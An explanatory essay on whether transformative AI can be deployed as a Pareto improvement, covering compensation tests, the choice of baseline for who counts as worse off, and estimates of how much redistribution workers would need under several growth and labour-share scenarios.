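# Can transformative AI be deployed so that no one is left worse off?

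## What a Pareto improvement is, and why AI does not produce one by itself

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. A reform that enriches millions of people but costs one shopkeeper ten dollars is not a Pareto improvement. The question here is whether artificial intelligence could spread through the economy without leaving anyone worse off. Technological progress means, more or less by definition, that an economy can produce more from the same inputs, but it doesn't follow that everyone gets more.

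Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy was already using this comparison when Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, tried to clarify it because most people who encountered the definition misread it. The definition is loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that nobody has spelled out what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which machines do every economically valuable task better than humans and without human help. The choice of definition affects how many people might need compensation. Under the loose one, the losers might be a minority of workers, with most people still earning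 a wage, while under the strict one almost everybody who lives on wages is a potential loser.

### Could compensate and does compensate

Suppose Ruth and Tom each earn 200. A new AI system raises Ruth's income by 100 and cuts Tom's by 30, so they now earn 300 and 170. Their total income has risen by 70, but this is not a Pareto improvement because Tom is poorer. If Ruth pays Tom 30, they have 270 and 200, and the change becomes a Pareto improvement. Any payment from 30 to 100 would achieve this, so they could still disagree about the amount.

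Economists call a change a potential Pareto improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, whether or not they do. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test, now named after them, in 1939 to answer an objection from Lionel Robbins. Earlier in the decade, Robbins had argued that economists, as economists, should not weigh one person's gain against another's loss. His argument cast doubt even on textbook reforms such as the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, because repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Roy Harrod pointed out in 1938 that calling repeal a gain for the whole community meant treating everyone affected as equal in some sense. Robbins thought this unwarranted, as the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts.

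Kaldor replied that economists did not need such a comparison. They only had to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating the landlords for their losses. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes him as saying that whether the landlords should actually be paid was "a political question".

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, adopted the same test but worried more about compensation. Hicks wrote that past progress had mostly gone ahead without it and had built up "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name." Hicks therefore wanted economists to get used to considering each reform together with some measure of compensation. In a footnote, however, Hicks discussed the hard-boiled economists' argument that the losers ought to have allowed for the risk, and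 thought it was probably decisive when the change was an invention.

The standard objection is that the test adds nothing if Ruth pays, because the result is then an ordinary Pareto improvement. If she doesn't pay, Tom is 30 poorer, and the fact that she could have paid doesn't help him. Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, adds that the unpaid version could count as an improvement only if we add up gains and losses and count every dollar equally. But that is a value judgment, which Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid.

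Kanbur applies the same numbers to two equally poor people, one of whom gains 100 while the other loses 30. Suppose redesigning the policy costs 10 but leaves each of them 30 better off. The total gain drops from 70 to 60, but Kanbur would still take the redesign. This is partly because he is unwilling to let one poor person's gain cancel another's loss, and partly because losers fight back and the fight uses up resources.

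The Kaldor–Hicks test still has a modest use. If a change fails it, the winners gain too little to compensate the losers. Passing is therefore necessary for a Pareto improvement, though far from sufficient.

The compensation test is less reliable when prices change a lot. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that if a change brings more of one good and less of another, the test can approve the change and then also approve reversing it. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that adding up gains and losses in money is safe when relative prices don't change. Under transformative AI, they probably will. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, suggests that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. A payment that seems to compensate someone fully at the old rents might therefore be too small once rents rise.

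### How output can rise while people lose

Technology moves income around through two channels, according to Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*.

One channel is the surplus that goes to innovators. Any number of people can use an idea at once, but a patent or trade secret lets its owner keep others out and charge for access. Where few people have the skill to compete, or where the first firm to enter can deter others by threatening to cut prices, the owner earns a rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource or firm in its present use. If plenty of equally able innovators could enter, competition would push the expected rent to zero, although a few would still win enormous sums and most would earn little. This channel mainly determines who gets the new income, but it also leaves some people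 worse off, since part of an innovator's return may be profit that rivals would otherwise have earned.

Most of the losers are harmed through the other channel, changes in the prices of labour, land and capital. Korinek (2019), in *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI system that replaces radiologists. Diagnosis gets better and people use more of it, so output grows. But the market wage of radiologists who specialise in reading images falls, while nurses and the specialists who rely on radiologists can do more and earn more. The price changes are zero-sum because the buyer of a service gains whatever the seller loses, so some of what radiologists used to earn now goes to people who did nothing in particular to bring that about.

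*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models this with two groups of workers, those whom AI complements and those for whom it substitutes. AI raises the wages of the first group and lowers the wages of the second, so a Pareto improvement requires a transfer from the first to the second. For the hospital, that would mean taxing nurses to compensate higher-paid radiologists. Korinek considers this impractical because no tax system is that finely tuned, and notes that some people would also find it unfair.

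The harsher case is a machine that can do any worker's job. Korinek and Stiglitz write output as Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Human and machine labour are added together, so they are perfect substitutes. The function has constant returns to scale (doubling all the inputs doubles the output), so in competitive markets wages and returns to capital add up to total output. Adding one machine raises output by the going wage, which is exactly what the machine's owner is paid, so there is nothing new for anyone else. Labour is now more plentiful, so the wage falls, and existing capital gains what existing labour loses.

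In a made-up example, output is the square root of capital times labour, with 100 units of capital and 100 human workers. Output is 100, and workers and capital owners get 50 each. Then 300 machines arrive, each doing the work of one worker. Output doubles to 200, and the wage falls by half. The human workers now get 25 in total, the machines' owners 75 and the owners of capital 100. Before the cost of the machines, the owners gain 125 in total and the workers lose 25. If the machines are cheap, the owners could easily compensate the workers, but nothing in the market makes them do so.

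Wages may or may not recover over time. If investors respond by building more ordinary capital, the wage can return to its original level. Workers are then no worse off in absolute terms, although labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that this recovery fails if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Landowners then absorb the gains and real wages fall. Even if production needs no land, workers need it for housing and have to bid against people who have become much richer. In simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, output grew more than tenfold within 20 years under transformative AI, while labour income eventually fell to nearly nothing.

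The historical evidence is mixed. Living standards in the advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Yet total US income almost tripled over the four decades before 2019 while, by Korinek's account, the average real wage of regular American workers fell. Trade, weaker unions and tax policy played a part, as well as technology. Korinek and Stiglitz explain the earlier gains by arguing that industrial-age innovators needed educated workers, so publicly funded schooling was in their interest. That interest may disappear once machines are smart enough, so the earlier gains may not be repeated.

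### When a Pareto improvement is possible

Whether the winners can fully compensate the losers depends on how well markets work and how much income is lost in transferring it. Korinek and Stiglitz distinguish four situations.

If every market were perfect, including a market for insurance against technological change, AI would produce a Pareto improvement without government intervention. People would buy insurance "behind the veil of ignorance", before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. Once the technology arrived, the policies would transfer money from winners to losers, leaving everyone better off.

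No such insurance market exists, for several reasons. Nobody can write a contract about an invention that nobody has thought of. By the time the idea is clear enough to insure against, the danger is real and the premium has risen, which is itself a loss. The natural sellers of the insurance are the likely winners, who know more about the technology than the buyers do. And an innovator who had given up all the returns through such insurance would have little reason to innovate. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that redistribution substitutes for the missing insurance and so makes the economy more efficient, judged from before the innovation occurs. This is also a reasonable reply to Hicks's footnote. A radiologist could perhaps have saved more or picked another specialty, but could not have bought the insurance that would be available in a well-functioning market.

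The next case has no insurance, but governments can move money at no cost through lump-sum transfers, which do not depend on anything a person can change and so distort no choices. Other markets still work perfectly. A Pareto improvement is always possible here, because there is more to share and sharing it wastes nothing, but it isn't automatic. If no payment comes, workers are right to resist, and Korinek and Stiglitz describe the Luddites, who opposed automation in the English textile industry, as responding rationally. Workers might also reject a payment that exactly covers their loss, such as 30 for Tom. In ultimatum games, experiments in which one player proposes a split and the other can veto it, people often reject offers they think unfair, even though refusing costs them money.

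In practice, redistribution has a cost because taxes and benefits change how people behave, so a Pareto improvement may or may not be possible. If a third of every dollar is lost, Ruth has to give up 45 for Tom to receive 30, and she still keeps 55. If four fifths are lost, she has to give up 150, which is more than she gained. She breaks even when 70 percent is lost. Korinek and Stiglitz are fairly hopeful about AI, though they can't rule out failure. Many of AI's gains would be windfalls that a well-designed tax could reach without doing much damage, and governments can also change patent and competition law. Korinek and Stiglitz are also sceptical of innovators who promise to support workers once they are rich enough.

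The worst case is imperfect markets, where a Pareto improvement may be impossible even if redistribution costs nothing, because technological progress can shrink what the economy can achieve. Korinek and Stiglitz illustrate this with American farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down crop prices, and farm incomes fell with them. Farmers needed money to move to the cities, but their land had lost its value and lenders wouldn't lend. They also couldn't afford what city factories made, so urban workers suffered too. Both groups were worse off, so neither had gains that could be used to compensate the other. On this reading of the Depression, which is one of several, wartime government spending got people out by helping them move and retrain. Korinek and Stiglitz say this case does not necessarily describe AI. They also note that innovators sometimes profit from inventions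 that leave society with less, such as high-frequency trading, though they doubt that this problem applies to most of AI.

It is hard to tell which case an economy is in, because all anyone observes is that some people have gained and others have lost. Redistribution always has costs and markets always have flaws, so the practical question is whether these are small enough to leave no one worse off. If every person counts, they almost never are. For example, the owner of a firm loses when a better AI product drives it out of business. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore look at broad groups and leave individual bad luck to the social safety net.

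Anyone who wants to deploy AI without leaving people worse off has to decide what "worse off" is measured against, and for whom, and then estimate the losses. The money to compensate the losers has to come from the winners without destroying the gain, and it has to reach the people who lost. The winners must keep paying after the technology is in place and they no longer need anyone's consent. Some of the losers will live in countries that can't tax the AI, and some will have lost things that money may not replace.

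## Choosing the baseline: worse off than what, and who is counted

Ana is a 45-year-old translator who earns 60,000 a year. Her clients switch to AI and her pay falls to 40,000. AI also makes many goods cheaper, so the things she used to buy for 100 now cost 90. And it leads to a new medicine for a disease she might get. She would pay 2,000 a year, on top of its price, to have that medicine available.

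Compared with her old pay, Ana has lost 20,000 a year. But 54,000 now buys everything that 60,000 used to buy, so a payment of 14,000 would restore her old standard of living. If the medicine counts too, 12,000 is enough. It probably should count, because a Pareto improvement depends on how well off people are, not just on what they earn. However, the 2,000 for the medicine is the least certain of these figures, and Ana doesn't receive it as money she could spend on rent.

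### Today's income or the no-AI path

These sums all compare Ana with her life just before AI arrived. The alternative baseline is the no-AI path, the income she would have had over time if nobody had deployed the AI. Suppose her pay would have risen by 1 percent a year after inflation, averaging about 66,000 over the twenty years until she retired at 65. At the new prices, she would need 59,400 to live that well. If her actual pay stays at 40,000, she is short by an average of 17,400 a year, even counting the medicine's value.

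Using today's income as the baseline also misses some people whom AI leaves worse off. A nurse whose pay rises from 50,000 to 52,000 over a decade counts as better off. But if that pay would have reached 55,000 without AI, and prices would have been the same either way, the nurse is 3,000 a year worse off by the end of the decade.

Nobody can observe the no-AI path. Translators might have lost work anyway, to older software or to cheaper competitors abroad. If Ana's pay would have fallen to an average of 50,000 without AI, her shortfall is only 3,000 a year. One way to estimate the path is to follow similar workers whose jobs survived, but this gets harder as AI reaches more occupations and fewer unaffected workers remain.

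People can also disagree about what was theirs to begin with. Stiglitz (1998), in *The Private Uses of Public Interests*, describes a plan from his time as an economic adviser to President Clinton. Public dams were selling electricity far below the market price and often lacked the money to expand. Under the plan, private firms would bid for the right to upgrade the dams and would sell the extra power at market prices, while existing customers would keep the same amount of cheap power. No customer would lose anything compared with the present. But customers who had expected the government to upgrade the dams and sell them the extra power cheaply would be worse off than they had expected. They also feared that the plan would draw attention to their subsidy and end it, and this fear probably had more effect.

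A Pareto improvement requires only that workers don't lose, but a government could also promise them a share of the gains. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, this choice determines whether taxes eventually fall or keep rising as AI improves. If the government keeps the workers whom AI replaces at their pre-AI level of consumption, the tax rate on the workers who build AI rises at first because the replaced workers' wages are falling. It later falls because the taxed workers have become so rich that a smaller fraction of their pay is enough. If everyone is to gain equally, the tax rate has to keep rising because the market keeps widening the gap between the two groups' wages. Only AI grows in this model, so consumption before AI is the same as consumption without it. If AI doubled national income, protecting Ana from a loss would give her a living standard worth 60,000 at the old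 prices, while an equal share of the gains would give her one worth 120,000.

### One year or a whole lifetime

Over twenty working years, Ana's shortfall compared with the no-AI path adds up to 348,000. But she keeps benefiting from AI after she retires. Suppose she lives to 85 on a pension of 30,000 that would have been the same without AI. Lower prices save her 3,000 a year and the medicine is worth another 2,000, so she gains 100,000 over her retirement. Over the rest of her life, ignoring interest, her net loss is 248,000, or 12,400 for each year of work.

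Whether a younger person counts as worse off can depend on the time frame. A translator aged 25 might lose 12,000 a year for five years while retraining, then gain 5,000 a year for the next 35. She comes out 115,000 ahead over her lifetime, but she still has to pay rent at 26, and a bank is unlikely to lend against gains from a technology whose effects nobody can predict. A lifetime total therefore makes sense for people with savings but hides years of hardship for people without them.

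It makes even less sense to measure gains and losses over more than a lifetime. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss the view that repeated innovation eventually makes everybody richer, even if it first hurts an entire generation. They think the first industrial revolution may have worked this way. But a weaver who died poor was still left worse off, because the wages of later generations did nothing for him.

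### Before or after people know how it turned out

Before anyone deployed the AI, Ana's loss was only a risk. Suppose there were ten occupations of equal size, and everyone knew that AI would hit one of them but not which. Workers in the other nine would gain 5,000 a year each, and those in the affected one would lose 17,400, so each worker could expect to gain 2,760 on average. Everyone is therefore better off judged beforehand (ex ante), but one worker in ten is much worse off judged by what actually happens (ex post).

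Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, ask whether having faced equal risks is any comfort when a new technology such as the car kills a few pedestrians. In their main example, one policy gives 900 units of well-being to either Janet or John, with equal chances, and nothing to the other. A second policy gives both of them 400 for certain. Judged ex ante, by each person's prospects, the gamble is better because each can expect 450. Judged ex post, by the outcome, it always leaves one of them 900 ahead of the other, so a policymaker who cares about equality might reject it. Adler and Sanchirico favour the ex post view and accept that it will sometimes mean rejecting a policy that would have improved everyone's prospects.

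In Ana's case, the two views differ less than they seem to. If workers in the nine lucky occupations insured those in the unlucky one, every worker would be 2,760 better off for certain, and anyone who dislikes risk would prefer that to the gamble. So the ex ante view supports paying Ana if people would have bought the insurance. Korinek and Stiglitz use this argument to justify redistribution.

The odds were never really equal, either. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* lists translation among the work that AI can replace, so a 45-year-old translator like Ana who reads such a list has a rough idea of her own odds. Assuming equal odds is much more reasonable for a student choosing a career. The value of the medicine also depends on when we judge it. Ana would pay 2,000 to have it available, but if she never falls ill, she gets only peace of mind from it. Someone who counts only what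 actually happened might then put her shortfall at 19,400.

### Individuals or groups

According to Trebilcock, in *The political economy of policy transitions*, very few policy changes leave nobody worse off by their own valuation. One person who hates a change is enough to make it fail that test. Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, uses a tax of 10 cents a gallon on American motor fuel to show that the problem goes well beyond a few eccentrics.

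The tax costs the average household $91 a year and raises $90, and the reduction in carbon emissions is worth about $8 per household. In total, that is enough to leave everyone better off, but the government has to get the money to the right households. Sallee supposes that it returns the revenue according to household size and ages, income and location, which the tax system could plausibly use. These explain only a little over a third of the variation in what households lose. The payments differ from the actual loss by $44 on average, and 37 percent of households still end up worse off. Sallee proves that a Pareto improvement is impossible whenever the average error is more than twice the average gain, and here it is about five times the gain. Using a machine-learning method with more than three thousand variables barely improved the predictions. The government could simply refund what each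 household paid in fuel tax, but then the tax would give nobody a reason to use less fuel.

Compensating everyone who loses might be easier with AI than with a fuel tax, because AI may make the economy so much richer that the government can afford to overpay some people. Suppose Ana has a colleague whom the tax office can't distinguish from her, but who has lost nothing because the colleague's clients insist on a human. If the government splits Ana's 17,400 between them, she is still 8,700 short. Paying both of them 17,400 covers her loss but doubles the bill. A fuel tax doesn't produce enough surplus for this kind of overpayment. But losses from AI may be much harder to predict, because AI can change someone's wage, rent and pension all at once, while a fuel tax causes small losses through a single product.

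Sallee writes that for someone who just wants to maximise social welfare, worrying about the Pareto test is largely a distraction, since there is nothing special about the current distribution. He cares about losers because they can block reforms. Stiglitz saw this in Washington, where he found many "near-Pareto improvements" that would hurt only a small, narrowly defined group. For example, a more efficient legal system might hurt lawyers. He thought these reforms should go ahead, but they often didn't.

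The usual fallback is a weaker test, that no identifiable group is worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz prefer broad groups that are large enough to matter politically or economically, or that a specific policy could reach. The test becomes weaker as the groups get larger. The largest group is all workers together, and Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) compares their total income with what it would have been without AI. Suppose the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI and grows by 5 percent with it. After ten years, labour's share of national income could fall from 60 percent to about 45, and workers as a whole would still earn as much as they would have without AI. That total would not show Ana's loss, and the post acknowledges that particular occupations could still suffer big losses.

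Treating translators as a separate group helps, but not always. Suppose 60 of every 100 translators lose 17,400 a year, as Ana does, while the other 40 gain 27,000 by checking machine drafts in bulk. The average translator is 360 better off, so the group passes although most of its members are poorer. Judging the group by its average applies the Kaldor–Hicks test again, this time within the group. Using smaller groups reduces the problem, and so does reporting both the average and the number of members who lose. Choosing the groups before the results are in also helps, because otherwise someone can redraw them until every group passes.

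Depending on the baseline, then, Ana has lost anything from 20,000 a year to nothing.

| Baseline | Ana's loss per working year |
|---|---|
| Today's pay | 20,000 |
| Today's living standard, at the new prices | 14,000 |
| Today's living standard, counting the medicine | 12,000 |
| No-AI path, working years only | 17,400 |
| No-AI path, rest of her life | 12,400 |
| No-AI path, if translators' pay was falling anyway | 3,000 |
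| Her prospects before deployment, with equal odds | None (an expected gain of 2,760) |
| No-AI path, average of all translators | None (an average gain of 360) |
| No-AI path, all workers together | None, if total pay keeps up |

### Which losses deserve compensation

The Pareto test doesn't depend on whether people had any right to what they lost. When Britain passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, it provided £20 million for plantation owners, almost 40 percent of the government's budget. The Act initially freed only children under six and made everyone else "apprentices" until 1838 or 1840. Trebilcock says many abolitionists accepted these terms because they needed votes in the House of Lords, where the owners were powerful. Hardly anyone today would say the owners deserved the money. So nearly everyone thinks some losses don't merit compensation, but people disagree about which ones.

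One candidate for exclusion from the baseline is income that came from a lack of competition. Peco Energy, a Pennsylvania electric utility, asked for more than $3.6 billion from the state's electricity consumers when they became free to switch to cheaper suppliers, and it got more than a billion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared this to the Postal Service billing people who ship parcels by Federal Express. On this view, a firm doesn't own its customers, so it has lost nothing that belonged to it. The same could apply to Ana. If 10,000 of her old pay existed only because the law reserved court documents for licensed translators, her clients were overpaying by that much. Leaving it out cuts her shortfall on the no-AI path from 17,400 to 7,500.

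But the licence is hard to separate from the work that went into getting it. Trebilcock notes that people invest on the basis of existing policies, and that governments sometimes deliberately encourage them to. If Ana spent three years qualifying because the state required it, some of the 10,000 is a return on those years.

Expectations matter for people who have planned their lives around a rule. Inaraja Vera (2024) gives the example of a retired woman who has sold most of her assets and leases out her water rights to cover her basic living expenses. A reform that cancels those rights would take away much of her income when she can do little to replace it. Trust in the system matters too. According to a Cato Institute article, the economist Harold Hochman suggested in 1974 that people may stop believing the system is fair if it does nothing for those who suffer windfall losses when the rules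 change.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, thinks the appeal to expectations is circular, because whether people can reasonably expect compensation depends on whether governments usually provide it. Kaplow treats a change in the law like a flood or a shift in the market. People who know that the government will pay for flood damage build too much near the river, and by the same reasoning, people who know it will top up translators' pay have less reason to avoid the profession. Kaplow also points out that changes produce undeserved gains as often as undeserved losses. The value of a medical degree depends on future tax, immigration and malpractice rules, which can raise a doctor's income as well as lower it. Anyone who wants to compensate people for such losses should therefore at least consider taxing the gains.

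This argument is stronger for investors than for workers. A shareholder can own shares in a hundred companies, but Ana has one career, and no insurer would have covered it against AI. She also chose it more than twenty years ago, so paying her now can't change that choice. It could still influence students who are choosing careers today because, as Kaplow says, people learn to expect what governments actually do, regardless of what they announce. That is a reason to be careful about promising full pay until retirement to people who knowingly enter a declining profession, but it is only a weak reason to deny Ana compensation.

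Another argument for compensation is that losing something hurts more than never having had it. Stiglitz cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people are far more sensitive to losses than to gains. If so, even 17,400 might not make Ana feel fully compensated. However, *Enlarging the Societal Pie Through Wise Legislation* treats people's attachment to the status quo as a bias that helps explain why governments miss good reforms. Both views can be right, since the distress is real and should count as harm, while people may also overestimate beforehand how bad a change will be.

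In *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, Green (2019) argues that existing theories tend towards extremes, either protecting people from the change completely or leaving them to bear all their losses. Green prefers policies that give people the time and ability to adapt. His standard example is coal workers who lose out from climate laws. For Ana, this might mean a few years of income support and paid retraining. This support would cover most of her loss if she found comparable work within five years, but at 45 she may not, and more of her loss would then go uncovered.

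Paying for adaptation may well be the better policy, but it doesn't change what Ana lost. From here on, "worse off" means worse off than on the no-AI path. We judge this by group and report individual losses where they have been measured. Using today's income as the baseline would credit AI with growth that was coming anyway, and requiring that no individual lose would settle the question before anyone looked at the evidence. Income from a licence or a monopoly counts as a loss when it disappears, even if nobody ought to replace it. For now, we measure only money, which leaves out social rank and the risk of catastrophe.

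## Estimating the total bill

The broadest group that AI could leave worse off is workers as a whole. Their loss is also the easiest to estimate, because their total income depends only on the size of the economy and labour's share of it. Suppose that without AI, GDP would be 100 and workers would receive 60 percent of it. With AI, GDP is 150 and workers receive 36 percent, or 54. That is 6 less than they would have had without AI, a shortfall equal to 4 percent of the new GDP.

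In symbols, let Y₀ be GDP without AI and Y₁ be GDP with it, and let s₀ and s₁ be labour's share in each case. Workers would have earned s₀ × Y₀, and they actually earn s₁ × Y₁. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by Y₁ gives the bill as a share of GDP with AI:

Transfer needed = s₀ × (Y₀ ÷ Y₁) − s₁

If the answer is negative, workers as a group are ahead and need nothing.

### Three ten-year cases

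In the Marginal Revolution post on redistribution, the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates the bill under three views of what AI will do. All three assume that without AI, the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year and labour's share would have stayed at 60 percent. On those assumptions, if GDP is 100 today, it would reach 121.9 after ten years, and workers would receive 73.1.

The pessimistic case follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to replace few workers because it isn't productive enough to do so profitably. Growth is 2.1 percent and labour's share falls to 56.6 percent. GDP is then 123.1 and workers receive 69.7, leaving them 3.5 short, or 2.8 percent of GDP. (Tabarrok gives 2.7 percent, probably because of rounding.) In the middle case, AI also creates new work, and workers come out ahead. The most dramatic case follows Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.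 AI displaces three quarters of labour income, but the economy grows by 10 percent a year.

| Growth with AI | Labour share | GDP after ten years | Workers' income | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no AI) | 60% | 121.9 | 73.1 | – |
| 2.1% | 56.6% | 123.1 | 69.7 | About 2.7% of GDP |
| 4.1% | 51.4% | 149.5 | 76.8 | None |
| 10% | 22.9% | 259.4 | 59.4 | About 5.3% of GDP |

The 5.3 percent bill is larger but much easier to pay. With 10 percent growth, the owners of capital gain about 151 compared with the no-AI path, and workers need only 14 of that to be no worse off. With 2.1 percent growth, the owners gain 4.7 and workers need 3.5, about three quarters of the gain. The slow-growth case stops being a potential Pareto improvement if more than about a quarter of each dollar is lost in transfer, while the fast-growth case remains one with losses of up to 90 percent.

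Slow growth with displacement is the hard case because, as Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the whole wage bill for a task moves to capital when a machine takes it over, however small the cost saving. If a machine does for 98 what workers did for 100, the workers lose 100 of pay and the saving to share out is only 2. If it does the job for 20, they still lose 100, but the saving is 80. A really bad outcome would combine the smallest growth figure, 2.1 percent, with the largest displacement, a fall in labour's share to 22.9 percent. The bill would then be 36.5 percent of GDP.

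The slow-growth case rests on Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.66 percent over ten years. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that the estimate is low because it limits the total gain by the share of GDP that AI-suited tasks make up. The estimate assumes that AI does well on only some tasks and struggles where checking the work is expensive or the right answer is unclear. That assumption gets harder to defend as AI improves, though firms may not adopt better AI quickly.

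A ten-year total can also hide a worse year earlier on. With 10 percent growth, workers break even after five years if their share is then about 41 percent. A steady decline from 60 to 22.9 percent over the ten years would leave their share almost exactly at that level in year five. But if displacement outpaced growth and the share had already fallen to 30 percent by then, the bill that year would be 11 percent of GDP, twice the bill in year ten.

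### Paying the bill by cutting payroll taxes

Tabarrok suggests that much of the compensation could come from taxing wages less. Federal payroll taxes, which help fund public pensions and health care for older Americans, raise about 6 percent of GDP. The government could cut them and replace the revenue with a broad consumption tax, which people would also pay when they spent income from capital or accumulated wealth. Payroll taxes raise more than the 5.3 percent of GDP needed in the fast-growth case, so cutting them looks like enough even then.

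However, payroll taxes shrink along with wages. A payroll tax of a tenth of labour income raises 6 percent of GDP when labour's share is 60 percent, but only 2.3 percent when the share is 22.9 percent. Abolishing the tax would then cover less than half the bill. Workers would also pay some of the consumption tax themselves. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that labour taxes in general may raise less money just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

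In the slow-growth case, payroll taxes would still raise 5.7 percent of GDP, about twice the bill. But workers would do much of the spending that the new tax falls on, so they would lose a good part of what they gained. People without jobs would also gain nothing from a payroll tax cut, and Tabarrok would add direct payments for them. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) object on political grounds that Americans see their pensions and health care in old age as earned by paying in, and that funding these programmes from general taxes would undermine that view.

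### Will labour's share fall?

In the standard economic models, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. The economist Philip Trammell explains why in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). If machines can do everything people can and far outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income, just as the world's non-Italians together earn more than its Italians. Italians still earn more by trading with everyone else than they would alone, and Trammell thinks wages could likewise rise while labour's share collapses, although he also thinks wages could fall to zero.

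A fall in labour's share of income doesn't by itself mean that workers need compensation. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers labour's share whenever firms can substitute AI for workers easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above one). With the paper's main settings, 10 percent more AI raises output by 1.38 percent and wages by 0.35 percent. Because wages rise, the compensation bill is zero, even though labour's share falls by about 1 percent.

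Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and estimate that more automation would raise average wages in all twelve of the industrialised countries they studied. The average wage is labour's share of output times output per hour. They estimate that in the United States, lowering the share by 1 percent, say from 60 to 59.4, raises output per hour enough to leave wages 2.4 percent higher. By this reckoning, the falling share contributed about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

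That result assumes competitive markets. If labour's share falls because firms have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. The estimate also comes from a period when labour's share in America was falling by about 0.1 percent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting what would happen if it fell by a quarter over a few years.

Others doubt that labor's share of income will fall much. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that a collapse requires an extreme assumption, either that people have no comparative advantage left in any task or that capital keeps accumulating without its return falling too low for people to keep saving. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that the American share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and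 the internet arrived. It calculates that the share would have to fall from 57 to about 21 percent over ten years for tax revenue to be below today's level.

But today's revenue is the wrong baseline for deciding whether workers are worse off. ITIF assumes the same economic growth whether or not labour's share falls. If the share fell from 57 to 21 percent of GDP, the government would collect about as much as it does now, but workers would receive 36 percent of GDP less than if the share had stayed at 57 percent.

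The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, one speaker cites research finding that labour's share hasn't fallen if the accounting rules stay the same. One possible explanation raised in the discussion is that nothing has yet been completely automated, because even a highly automated factory uses machines that people helped to make. If people have been necessary for everything so far, we can't infer much from a stable share in the past about a future in which they aren't.

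Even then, people might still pay for things because a human provides them, such as a concert. Trammell illustrates this with a formula for well-being, u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is what machines provide and L is what people provide. Machines can offer up to ten times as much well-being as people. But each extra unit of machine output adds less well-being than the one before, and eventually this added benefit falls faster than the quantity grows. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices are proportional to the well-being added by the last unit. Labour's share of spending is then 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10.

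Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because human work isn't the only thing that would stay scarce. Natural beaches, minerals and patented goods would too. People might also spend heavily on contests such as lawsuits, marketing and war, where success depends on having more than the other side. They may never tire of some machine-provided goods, such as extra years of life. Going to a concert by human performers would also take time away from far better machine-made entertainment. Trammell concludes that labour's share will probably approach zero in the long run, with demand for human work only slowing the fall. This long-run argument doesn't settle what the share will be in ten years.

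In the United States, workers' share of nonfarm business output was already down to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure and reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which pay and benefits come to less than half of gross domestic income. AI may not have had much to do with the decline. Interviewed in Roytburg's *'I don't think there's a floor'* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco attributes most of the gap between productivity and pay to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment.

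The shares with and without AI have to come from the same measure. Tabarrok's 60 percent is a conventional round number that doesn't match either official measure, so using it for the no-AI share and 52.7 percent for the share with AI would give a bill of 7 percent of GDP before AI had done anything. The share might also have kept falling without AI. If it would have fallen to 55 percent anyway, the bill in the fast-growth case drops from 5.3 to about 3 percent of GDP.

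### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, use a model of the American economy in which growth, labour's share of income and unemployment follow from the same assumptions about AI. These include how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much cheaper it makes each task, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how much new work it creates. The model covers only AI's effects on cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employs 62 percent of American workers, and leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

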